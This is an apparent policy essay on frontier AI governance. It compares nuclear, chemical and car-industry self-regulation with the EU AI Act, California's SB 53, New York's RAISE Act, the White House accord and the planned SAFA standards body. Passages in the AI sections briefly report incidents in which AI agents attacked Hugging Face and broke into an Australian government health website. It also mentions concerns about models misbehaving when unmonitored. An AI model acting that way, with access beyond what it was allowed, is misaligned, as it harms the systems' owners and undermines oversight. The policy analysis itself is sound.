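The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 damaged the standing of every company that ran a reactor. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) recounts that the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year on the advice of a panel set up by President Carter. Every operator of a commercial reactor joined.

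INPO sends teams of inspectors, including engineers borrowed from other companies, to watch a plant's staff at work. It grades each plant on a common scale and discloses the grades at a private meeting of chief executives. Around 2010, it covered 104 reactors at 66 sites, run by 26 utilities, with an inspection every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. A bad grade can also raise a plant's insurance premiums. Hovenkamp mentions a similar pressure in other industries, where insurers sometimes refuse to cover products that don't meet a private standard.

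Reactor safety improved. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by 2000. But it is unclear how much of this was due to INPO. After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also introduced many new requirements, from operator training to emergency planning, and stationed its own inspectors at the plants. Operators were also learning from experience. And because they all joined INPO at about the same time, there were no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that this is a general problem for self-regulation in concentrated industries.

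At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO identified serious problems but couldn't get them fixed alone. It later wrote to the owner, Philadelphia Electric, setting out a history of these problems that began with an evaluation in December 1984. According to TMIA, a local campaign group, INPO concluded a year after that evaluation that performance was still declining. In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors, which it attributed to complacency and a pattern of inattention to detail, but the fine didn't solve the problem either.

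On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the reactors shut down. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) says the NRC acted after its investigators had confirmed information about the plant. At a later hearing, the NRC said it had ordered the shutdown because operators on watch in the control room showed "pervasive inattentiveness" and managers failed to correct it. INPO then pressed the company's board committee in person for changes, and both the chairman and the president left early in 1988. By then the company could not sell electricity from the plant until the NRC was satisfied. INPO's criticism had accomplished much less in the two years before the shutdown.

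Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO, judged it highly successful but called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox quote him in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* and add that INPO twice gave its assessments to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case. They also note that few companies were involved and that government regulation limited competition among them, so a utility in Ohio could teach one in Georgia to run a reactor more safely without losing customers.

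The law also gave the companies a financial stake in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if a serious accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must help pay.

Peer inspection has limits even with this support. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it. INPO also keeps its reports secret, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold its copies. Secrecy probably makes plant staff more candid, but it means outsiders have to take INPO's success partly on trust.

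A presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered the same model for drilling, but wanted a private body only as a supplement to strong federal regulation. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the commission as saying that the whole industry's reputation, and perhaps its viability, "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members".

### Chemicals

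Chemical companies also shared a bad reputation. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans viewed the industry favourably, down from 30% ten years earlier. In October 1989 the industry's American trade association adopted Responsible Care, which every member had to join. The programme contained more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning.

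The practices set few requirements for results. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but each company set its own targets, and King and Lenox observe that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress. When the study appeared in 2000, the association had never expelled a member for poor performance, and a board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

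King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, but these were large and owned about a third of the plants. Companies already had to report toxic emissions to the EPA, so data were available for both members and nonmembers. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of one of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild solvent. They then compared each plant's emissions with their estimate of what a plant of its size and line of business would normally emit.

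Members had started out polluting more than comparable firms, and after 1990 they improved more slowly. The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but members were improving no faster than before the programme, while other firms had sped up. A stricter test, which followed the same firm before and after it joined or left, found no significant effect in either direction. Few firms joined or left during the study, so this test had little data. The safest reading is that membership did not speed up improvement. The evidence that it did harm is weaker.

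The effect of Responsible Care is hard to measure partly because firms choose whether to join. Companies that find it hard to cut pollution may join to get help or to deflect criticism, which would make the programme look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. One of their methods used conditions at a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. For instance, pressure from regulators in New Jersey might push a company to join, but shouldn't by itself change what the company's plant in Louisiana emits. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Average pollution was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of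 progress.

The same two economists found a much more favourable result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Self-interest may explain why accidents fell while pollution didn't. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, so firms that learn from one another how to avoid explosions will use what they learn without the threat of punishment. Most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

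Outside inspection alone doesn't seem to have done much to reduce accidents. Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory in 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found no significant effect on the chance or severity of accidents. Certification could still have reduced pollution, which the study did not examine. But Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which sets out King's views, treats both impartial checking and some outside power to discipline members as necessary.

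Responsible Care may even have weakened the pressure that created it. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to the others after Bhopal than before it, and that this spillover shrank once the self-regulatory body existed. Given the pollution results, some companies may have gained a better reputation without earning it by making their plants cleaner.

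Members and outsiders had to obey the same law, so these studies measure what self-regulation adds to public rules and do not directly compare private coordination with a binding standard. That law included the Clean Air Act, under which the EPA was requiring plants with large emissions of hazardous pollutants to match the best-controlled plants of their kind. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that economists disagree about how much voluntary pollution programmes add more generally, and that some find them quite effective.

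### Automatic emergency braking

Private coordination looks best in a recent case from the car industry. Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. In 1995, NTSB, the federal accident investigator, recommended collision warnings, an early form of crash-avoidance technology. NHTSA was slow to regulate such systems, which FOX 29's *US regulators to require automatic emergency braking for new cars, trucks* attributes to the agency's worry that the technology would change while it was writing the rule.

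In March 2016, 20 carmakers with about 99% of the American market promised to make automatic braking standard on nearly all their cars and light trucks by September 2022. NHTSA had negotiated the promise with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, and said it would make the feature standard about three years sooner than a regulation would. The two organisations published each company's progress every year. Consumer groups had petitioned for a binding rule in January 2016, and NHTSA rejected the petition a year later.

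The carmakers largely kept their commitment. Axios' *U.S. to require high-speed crash-avoidance tech on new cars* (2023) reported that about 90% of new vehicles had some form of automatic braking in May 2023. All 20 companies had met the commitment by the end of that year.

The promise required only modest braking, however. A system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 mph in a test at either 12 or 25 mph, so a car could hit the obstacle at 15 mph and still pass. It didn't have to detect pedestrians. Many carmakers added pedestrian detection anyway, and IIHS researchers found in 2022 that it reduced crashes with pedestrians by about 27%. But it made no difference on unlit roads at night, and most pedestrian deaths in the United States happen in the dark.

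Congress ordered a binding standard in 2021. IIHS's *Proposed AEB regulation is an important step for safety* (2023) describes NHTSA's first draft, which would have required cars to avoid hitting another vehicle at up to 50 mph. The final rule, FMVSS No. 127, was issued in May 2024 and was stricter. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must avoid a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, apply its brakes at up to 90 mph when a collision is imminent, and detect pedestrians by day and by night. A car has about six times as much kinetic energy at 62 mph as at 25 mph. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year and prevent 24,000 injuries, which gives a rough idea of how much preventable harm remained under the voluntary promise.

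No carmaker has had to comply with the rule yet, and most have until September 2029. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, called the rule disastrous and said it would make cars more expensive and annoy drivers without improving safety much. NHTSA rejected most of the industry's requests for changes, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). In January 2025, the Alliance asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reconsidered it. In March 2026, the government told the court that it was preparing to give carmakers more time, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

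On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline from 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in low light, and that safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. Land Line's *NHTSA* quotes the agency's fear that manufacturers could not certify their cars and so could not legally sell them. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* gives 2032 as the proposed date for small manufacturers. Despite that headline, the extension is only a proposal, and the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts it.

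The voluntary commitment therefore put basic automatic braking in almost every new car at least six years before the binding standard takes effect. Some of this would have happened without the commitment, because sensors were getting cheaper and IIHS safety ratings gave credit to cars with the feature. Carmakers also knew that regulation was the likely alternative. The NHTSA rule requires much more, and engineers may not be able to meet it by 2029. Carmakers raised a similar objection to exhaust limits in the 1970s. They were right that they couldn't meet the deadlines, but the limits later proved achievable.

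### When private coordination worked

| Private arrangement | Firms | Harm they shared | Who checked | Public penalty in reserve | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint work on car exhaust | Four large carmakers and a few small ones | Some public anger | Nobody independent | Weak before 1970 | Alleged delay |
| Voluntary grid rules | A large number of power companies | Blackouts that spread | Mostly other power companies | None for breaking the rules | Widespread breaches found in 2003 |
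| INPO | Every reactor operator | Reputation, and part of the bill for an accident | INPO and the NRC | Closure of the plant | Probably safer plants |
| Responsible Care | 130 to 160 | Reputation | The companies themselves until 2005 | None for breaking the codes | No gain on pollution, probably fewer accidents |
| Braking promise | 20 carmakers | Very little | NHTSA and IIHS | A binding rule | Kept, but undemanding |

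Firms can reach an agreement more easily when there are few of them, even if the agreement is harmful. A small membership helped both INPO and the diesel cartel, which had only three companies. The leading American AI developers are few enough to coordinate if the law let them, but they would have more trouble than INPO did getting every developer to join. Every company running a reactor in the United States needed a federal licence, so INPO had a complete list of potential members. Nobody has such a list of AI developers worldwide.

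Frontier AI developers are harmed by one another's failures, but less than nuclear utilities are. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, there were demands to regulate the whole industry, so one laboratory's failure can hurt the others. But AI companies, unlike nuclear utilities, compete for the same customers, so they may also gain business when a rival is disgraced. They also don't have to help pay for one another's accidents. A legislature could require them to through a shared liability scheme like the one for reactors, which would give each developer a financial reason to worry about the least careful developer.

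The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could become something like INPO's inspectors. INPO's grades matter partly because every plant is graded on the same scale, so a chief executive can see when his plant is worse than the others. An evaluator who works inside one laboratory, using methods agreed with it, can't provide this comparison. To provide it, evaluators would need common tests and access to all the leading developers.

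A credible public sanction is the condition AI companies most clearly lack. The Fable episode was drastic but unpredictable, whereas Philadelphia Electric had years of warnings about specific failings and could have avoided the shutdown by correcting them. Companies have less reason to support a private inspector when they can't predict the threat, because a good report might not protect them.

Whether companies keep a voluntary promise also depends on how much it costs them. Carmakers kept their commitment on brakes when the technology was cheap and already on sale, and chemical companies seem to have done best at preventing accidents that would have damaged their own plants. Sharing test methods or warnings about attacks also costs AI developers little, but holding back a finished model could cost them billions in revenue. None of the industries compared here kept a voluntary promise that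 expensive.

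## What rules and private arrangements govern frontier AI now?

The European Union and California already impose some binding duties on frontier AI developers, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Nearly all of these rules are management-based, meaning that a company must write a safety plan, follow it, publish parts of it and report serious incidents. None sets a safety test that every frontier model must pass. The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary arrangements.

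### European duties on models

The EU's AI Act sets separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, and for the systems that people build with them. If a recruitment company uses such a model to rank job applicants, it has built what the Act calls a high-risk system, and different duties apply. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems but not its rules for models.

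Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, must generally document how it built the model and share information about the model with businesses that build on it. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must assess and reduce severe risks, guard the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission.

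The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. Engineers estimate a model's total by multiplying its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. By this method, Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024 with 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would fall below the threshold, at 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

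The threshold only determines which developers have the extra duties, though it looks like a technical standard. A developer may sell a model far above it, and may argue to the Commission that the model doesn't belong in the class. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold if it finds the model just as capable.

The duties on models began to apply in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

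Those penalties are serious, but the inspector also needs specific requirements to check compliance against. The Act requires developers to test their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", without listing any.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting. Around 1,000 companies, researchers, campaign groups and others took part in the consultations.

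The Code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can show that they meet the Act by following the Code, while others have to show compliance in some other adequate way. The Code doesn't carry the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, and frontier models have no harmonised standard yet. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though it still has to obey the Act.

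Under the safety chapter, a signatory must consider at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of people. For each, the signatory defines levels of risk, decides which levels it would accept and explains why. It then tests the model and reports the results to the AI Office. Suppose one developer withholds any model that could help a biology student make a dangerous virus, while another withholds only models that could help a trained virologist make one. Both might comply if they justified their choices well enough.

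Some parts of the Code are more exact. A developer must bring in independent evaluators unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it can't find anyone qualified. It must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and serious harm to someone's health within 15. An inspector can check those deadlines more easily than whether a developer accepted too much risk, which takes expertise to judge and would probably be disputed.

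### The late standards for high-risk systems

The Act's duties on high-risk systems include accuracy, data quality and human oversight. CEN and its sister body CENELEC were meant to turn these into harmonised standards, as CEN had done for toys. In June 2026 Jan Ellsberger, the head of ETSI, the third European standards body, said the EU's AI rules would succeed only if companies had practical standards to build and test against (Preiss and Newman, 2026, *ETSI chief eyes larger AI role as EU grapples with standards gap*).

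The standards bodies missed an August 2025 deadline. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that by January 2026 they did not expect to deliver several standards until April 2027. Some governments wanted to freeze parts of the Act, arguing that companies couldn't comply without technical benchmarks. The Commission could have written binding common specifications itself, but planned to issue non-binding guidelines if the standards were still missing. The guidelines would give companies some help but leave inspectors without a binding specification to enforce.

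The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then postponed the duties. Systems for listed uses such as recruitment now have until December 2027, and AI built into regulated products such as lifts has until August 2028. The regulation's preamble says that late standards, and delays in setting up national authorities and testing bodies, had made compliance more burdensome than expected. It also calls for further standards for companies that must satisfy both the AI Act and older product laws.

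The same regulation shows how hard it is to avoid vague wording. It bans AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, if that outcome is foreseeable and the provider has no "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent or sufficiently reduce the abuse. The preamble lists methods such as filtering and refusal training, but sets no limit on how often a safeguard may fail.

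### Companies fill the gap

When the law requires "adequate" testing and nobody has published a definition, the company has to supply one. In Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, legal scholar Ignacio Cofone describes how a company records its interpretation of the law and why its system complies. If the system later harms someone, courts and regulators will probably start from that record because they have little other guidance, so the company will have helped write the standard by which they judge it.

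Cofone attributes the gap partly to underfunded standards bodies and partly to industry members who prefer loose specifications. He puts most weight on a difference in training, since engineers think about how systems fail and lawyers think about rights and responsibility. The AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be accurate and to allow human oversight. If nobody can effectively oversee the most accurate system, the people writing the standard have to decide how much accuracy to give up, and few people know enough about both engineering and law to do that.

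American employment law shows that officials can turn a broad legal rule into a measurable test. Congress banned hiring practices that unjustifiably disadvantage people by race or sex, but didn't say how to measure the disadvantage. Federal agencies supplied a method in 1978. They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disadvantage if it is less than four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate. For example, if an employer hires 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants, the ratio is 75%, which is below the threshold. The agencies wrote this rule for paper tests and haven't produced an equivalent for machine-learning tools, so the companies running those tools are working out their own.

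Cofone proposes that engineers and lawyers draft rules together from the start. His test of whether a rule works is whether a regulator can use it to judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. He applies this test mainly to systems that make decisions about people. Laws on frontier models often fail it too, though in the American states this is more because legislators chose that approach than because paperwork was late.

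### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these large developers must publish a framework describing how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft and uses outside evaluators. The law defines catastrophic risks as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident.

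In California, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment when it releases a new frontier model. It must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, so the state learns at least something about a company that keeps its best system in-house to speed up its own research. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

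SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable. A large developer that ignores its framework, or lies about its compliance, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer may rewrite the framework at any time if it publishes any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. The penalty is also small for companies of this size. If releasing a model a month early is worth $100 million, a single $1 million penalty won't deter a developer even if the state is certain to find out.

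A dispute in February 2026 showed how hard it can be to enforce a company's own safety framework. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as posing a high risk of cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model misbehaving, and that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing the model without them. OpenAI denied this, saying that those safeguards were for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. To resolve the dispute, California would have had to decide what OpenAI meant by that wording.

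The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced much of the bill with language from California's SB 53, so the final law mainly requires developers to publish a framework and report incidents. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and face penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The law also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

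Illinois' SB 315 follows the same approach but adds independent audits, which the California and New York laws do not require. An auditor can catch a company that ignores its own plan, but a company that faithfully follows a weak plan could still get a clean report.

The three laws set precise numbers for who has to comply, what counts as a catastrophe and how soon a company must report an incident, but none sets a test or a pass mark. Leaving these out may have been reasonable, given how little legislators knew about which tests predict dangerous behaviour. The laws also apply to companies that refuse to join voluntary schemes, and publishing the frameworks lets outsiders compare them.

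China has gone further towards setting a pass mark, but mostly for the content of models' answers. Companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public generally have to register with the authorities before launch, and a standard drafted by a national committee sets out how to test their models. A model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should. Many of the forbidden answers are political, such as incitement to overthrow the state. Officials could set these figures because they decide which answers are forbidden, but they cannot decide in the same way which test results show that a model will behave well when it is not monitored.

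### Federal testing without federal law

President Trump began his second term by revoking an order from President Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. He returned to the idea 17 months later, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Mintz's *AI* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary framework for the government to review advanced models before release. The Fable episode showed that this programme's requirements were unclear.

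CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, also tests models by agreement with their developers. Its predecessor signed the first such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, which gave government researchers access to major new models before and after release. These agreements don't let the researchers block a release. The Commerce Department's published guidance on AI risk is voluntary too, though it can have some indirect legal effect. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national standards into their frameworks. A company could meet that duty by describing the guidance it uses, without following all of it.

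### The White House accord

The most prominent voluntary arrangement is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator checks the controls, and an independent board committee oversees all of this.

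The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed Trump's "super intelligence" accord, along with OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The text leaves open the possibility of making its measures law later.

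The accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single way of testing models (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Two companies could therefore pass their audits after very different tests. The joint standards the signatories promised to develop may eventually make these tests more alike.

On 3 December the White House announced dates after meeting the companies, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company agreed to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Its board committee will "aim" to meet by 31 January too. Outsiders can check whether a company has met these dates, but they can't yet check what its minimum standards will require. The auditors are due to start work a month before the standards are ready.

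### A standards body run by the companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI formed a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023 to advance safety research, evaluations and best practices (Anthropic, *Frontier Model Forum*, 2023). Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum cannot punish a member that ignores its advice.

In 2026 the leading companies discussed a stronger arrangement. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wanted a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says that this body's reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of selling a model. According to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*, Bloomberg reported in July 2026 that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal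 for a regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. This account comes from 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of reporting by The Information, which relied on unnamed sources. Zuckerberg and Huang both signed the voluntary accord a few days after that report.

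OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its reported name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, describes FINRA as the model. Stockbrokers generally have to join FINRA, and a federal agency must approve most of its rules. But The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* says the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight, hoping to launch at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. SAFA would have neither mandatory membership nor federal approval of its rules unless Congress provided for them.

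The planned body would support outside testing before release, write common rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. It would also specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises. If it did these jobs well, it could give the accord's auditors the shared method they lack. The working group had not decided whether SAFA would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI, which some members thought had too few resources.

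SAFA would also decide which models need evaluation. 李 reports that the organisers did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models at first, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that SAFA would become a barrier to competitors who had no say in its rules. A court might share that concern, given how judges have treated standards bodies whose members used them against rivals. None of the three companies had announced a launch by early December.

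### How the promises have held

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about keeping them. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. For protecting model weights, the files that a thief would need to copy a model, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies may protect their weights better than this suggests, because disclosing security measures can help an attacker, but rivals have little reassurance of this when outsiders can't check.

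At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Most of the leading American developers did so, though xAI had only a draft by then. The 16 companies also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, so the promise could require very different things of different companies.

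Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 showed a similar problem with a promise to be transparent. Google made the model available to the public weeks before it published a safety report. The company said the early release was experimental, while 60 British politicians accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments. A definition of "release" would have prevented much of that argument.

Anthropic made one of the clearest promises in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it removed this unconditional pledge, and under the new policy it would not necessarily pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It promised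 instead to publish safety goals and regular risk reports.

OpenAI had added a similar condition in April 2025. It said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and would announce the change. Companies might set such conditions because they would take care if their rivals did too, or because they want a way out. Either way, a promise to take care is most needed when competition gets harder, and rivals can't count on a company to keep it then.

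Anthropic still paused some of its work after dropping the pledge. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each called for stricter rules and pointed to their companies' recent voluntary pauses in testing and releasing models. The pauses show that a frontier company will sometimes make a real sacrifice for safety when no law requires it. However, they followed alarming incidents, and each company decided for itself when to stop and restart.

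### The instruments side by side

| Instrument | Drafter | Binding? | Type of standard | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act duties on models | EU legislators | Yes | Management-based | The Commission's AI Office |
| Code of Practice | 13 independent experts, after consultation | No, but a recognised way to comply with the Act | Management-based, with fixed reporting deadlines | The AI Office and outside evaluators |
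| Standards for high-risk systems | CEN and CENELEC committees | No, but meeting them will give a presumption of conformity | Unfinished | Companies or testing bodies, then public authorities |
| California's SB 53 | State legislature | Yes | Management-based, with incident reports | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | State legislature and governor | From January 2027 | Management-based, with incident reports | State attorney general and a new state office |
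| Illinois' SB 315 | State legislature | Yes | Management-based, with audits | Independent auditors and the state |
| Companies' safety frameworks | Each company | Only where a law requires the company to follow them | Thresholds the company chooses | The company, sometimes with outside evaluators |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | No | Shared methods and advice | Nobody |
| Federal testing | US government | No, at least formally | Tests with no published pass mark | CAISI and other agencies |
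| White House accord | Issued by the White House, signed by six companies | No | Management-based | An auditor hired by each company |
| SAFA | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Planned as voluntary | Undecided | Possibly auditors it accredits |

A company can use much the same safety framework to meet its duties in the EU, California and New York, and under the accord. This saves work and could bring the rules closer together without a treaty. But it also makes the largest developers' frameworks more influential, because officials in each place will learn what a normal framework looks like mainly from the ones these companies send them.

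In November 2026, six governments, including France and Canada, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the declaration.

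On 10 November, the Australian government said it would legally require frontier AI companies to manage their security and serious risks, allow independent evaluations and report incidents rapidly. The same day, it released the findings of a review into how OpenAI agents had got into an Australian government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) says a new regulator would enforce these duties, with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. Companies would also have to respond to updated standards as the technology changed. The government has not yet said which models the law would cover, how large the penalties would be or when it would start.

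## Can binding standards keep pace with AI capabilities?

Australia's plan to make companies respond to updated standards will work only if somebody updates the standards in time. Regulators in older fields have often taken years to write a single standard, and AI models can change a great deal in one year.

### How long a standard takes

*Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, measured how long the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) took to set workplace safety standards. The 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 took an average of about seven years and nine months from the first public sign of work to the final rule. The slowest, on scaffolding at building sites, took 19 years. The fastest, an update of exposure limits for hundreds of air contaminants,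 took 15 months, but an appeals court later struck it down.

OSHA spends much of this time gathering evidence. It must show that a danger is significant and that each affected industry can carry out and afford the remedy. Its researchers usually need an employer's permission to visit a workplace. Getting approval for an industry survey takes at least a year, and consulting small businesses adds about eight months. OSHA's political leaders change roughly every three years, and new leaders tend to bring new priorities.

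These averages leave out standards that OSHA had not yet finished. For example, OSHA began work on a silica dust standard in 1997 and did not issue it until 2016.

OSHA is slower than most regulators. EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reports that OSHA takes 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency to set a standard. Deadlines seem to help, because OSHA averaged only about 55 months on the nine standards with a time frame set by Congress or a court, though Congress had also excused it from some of the usual steps for at least three of them.

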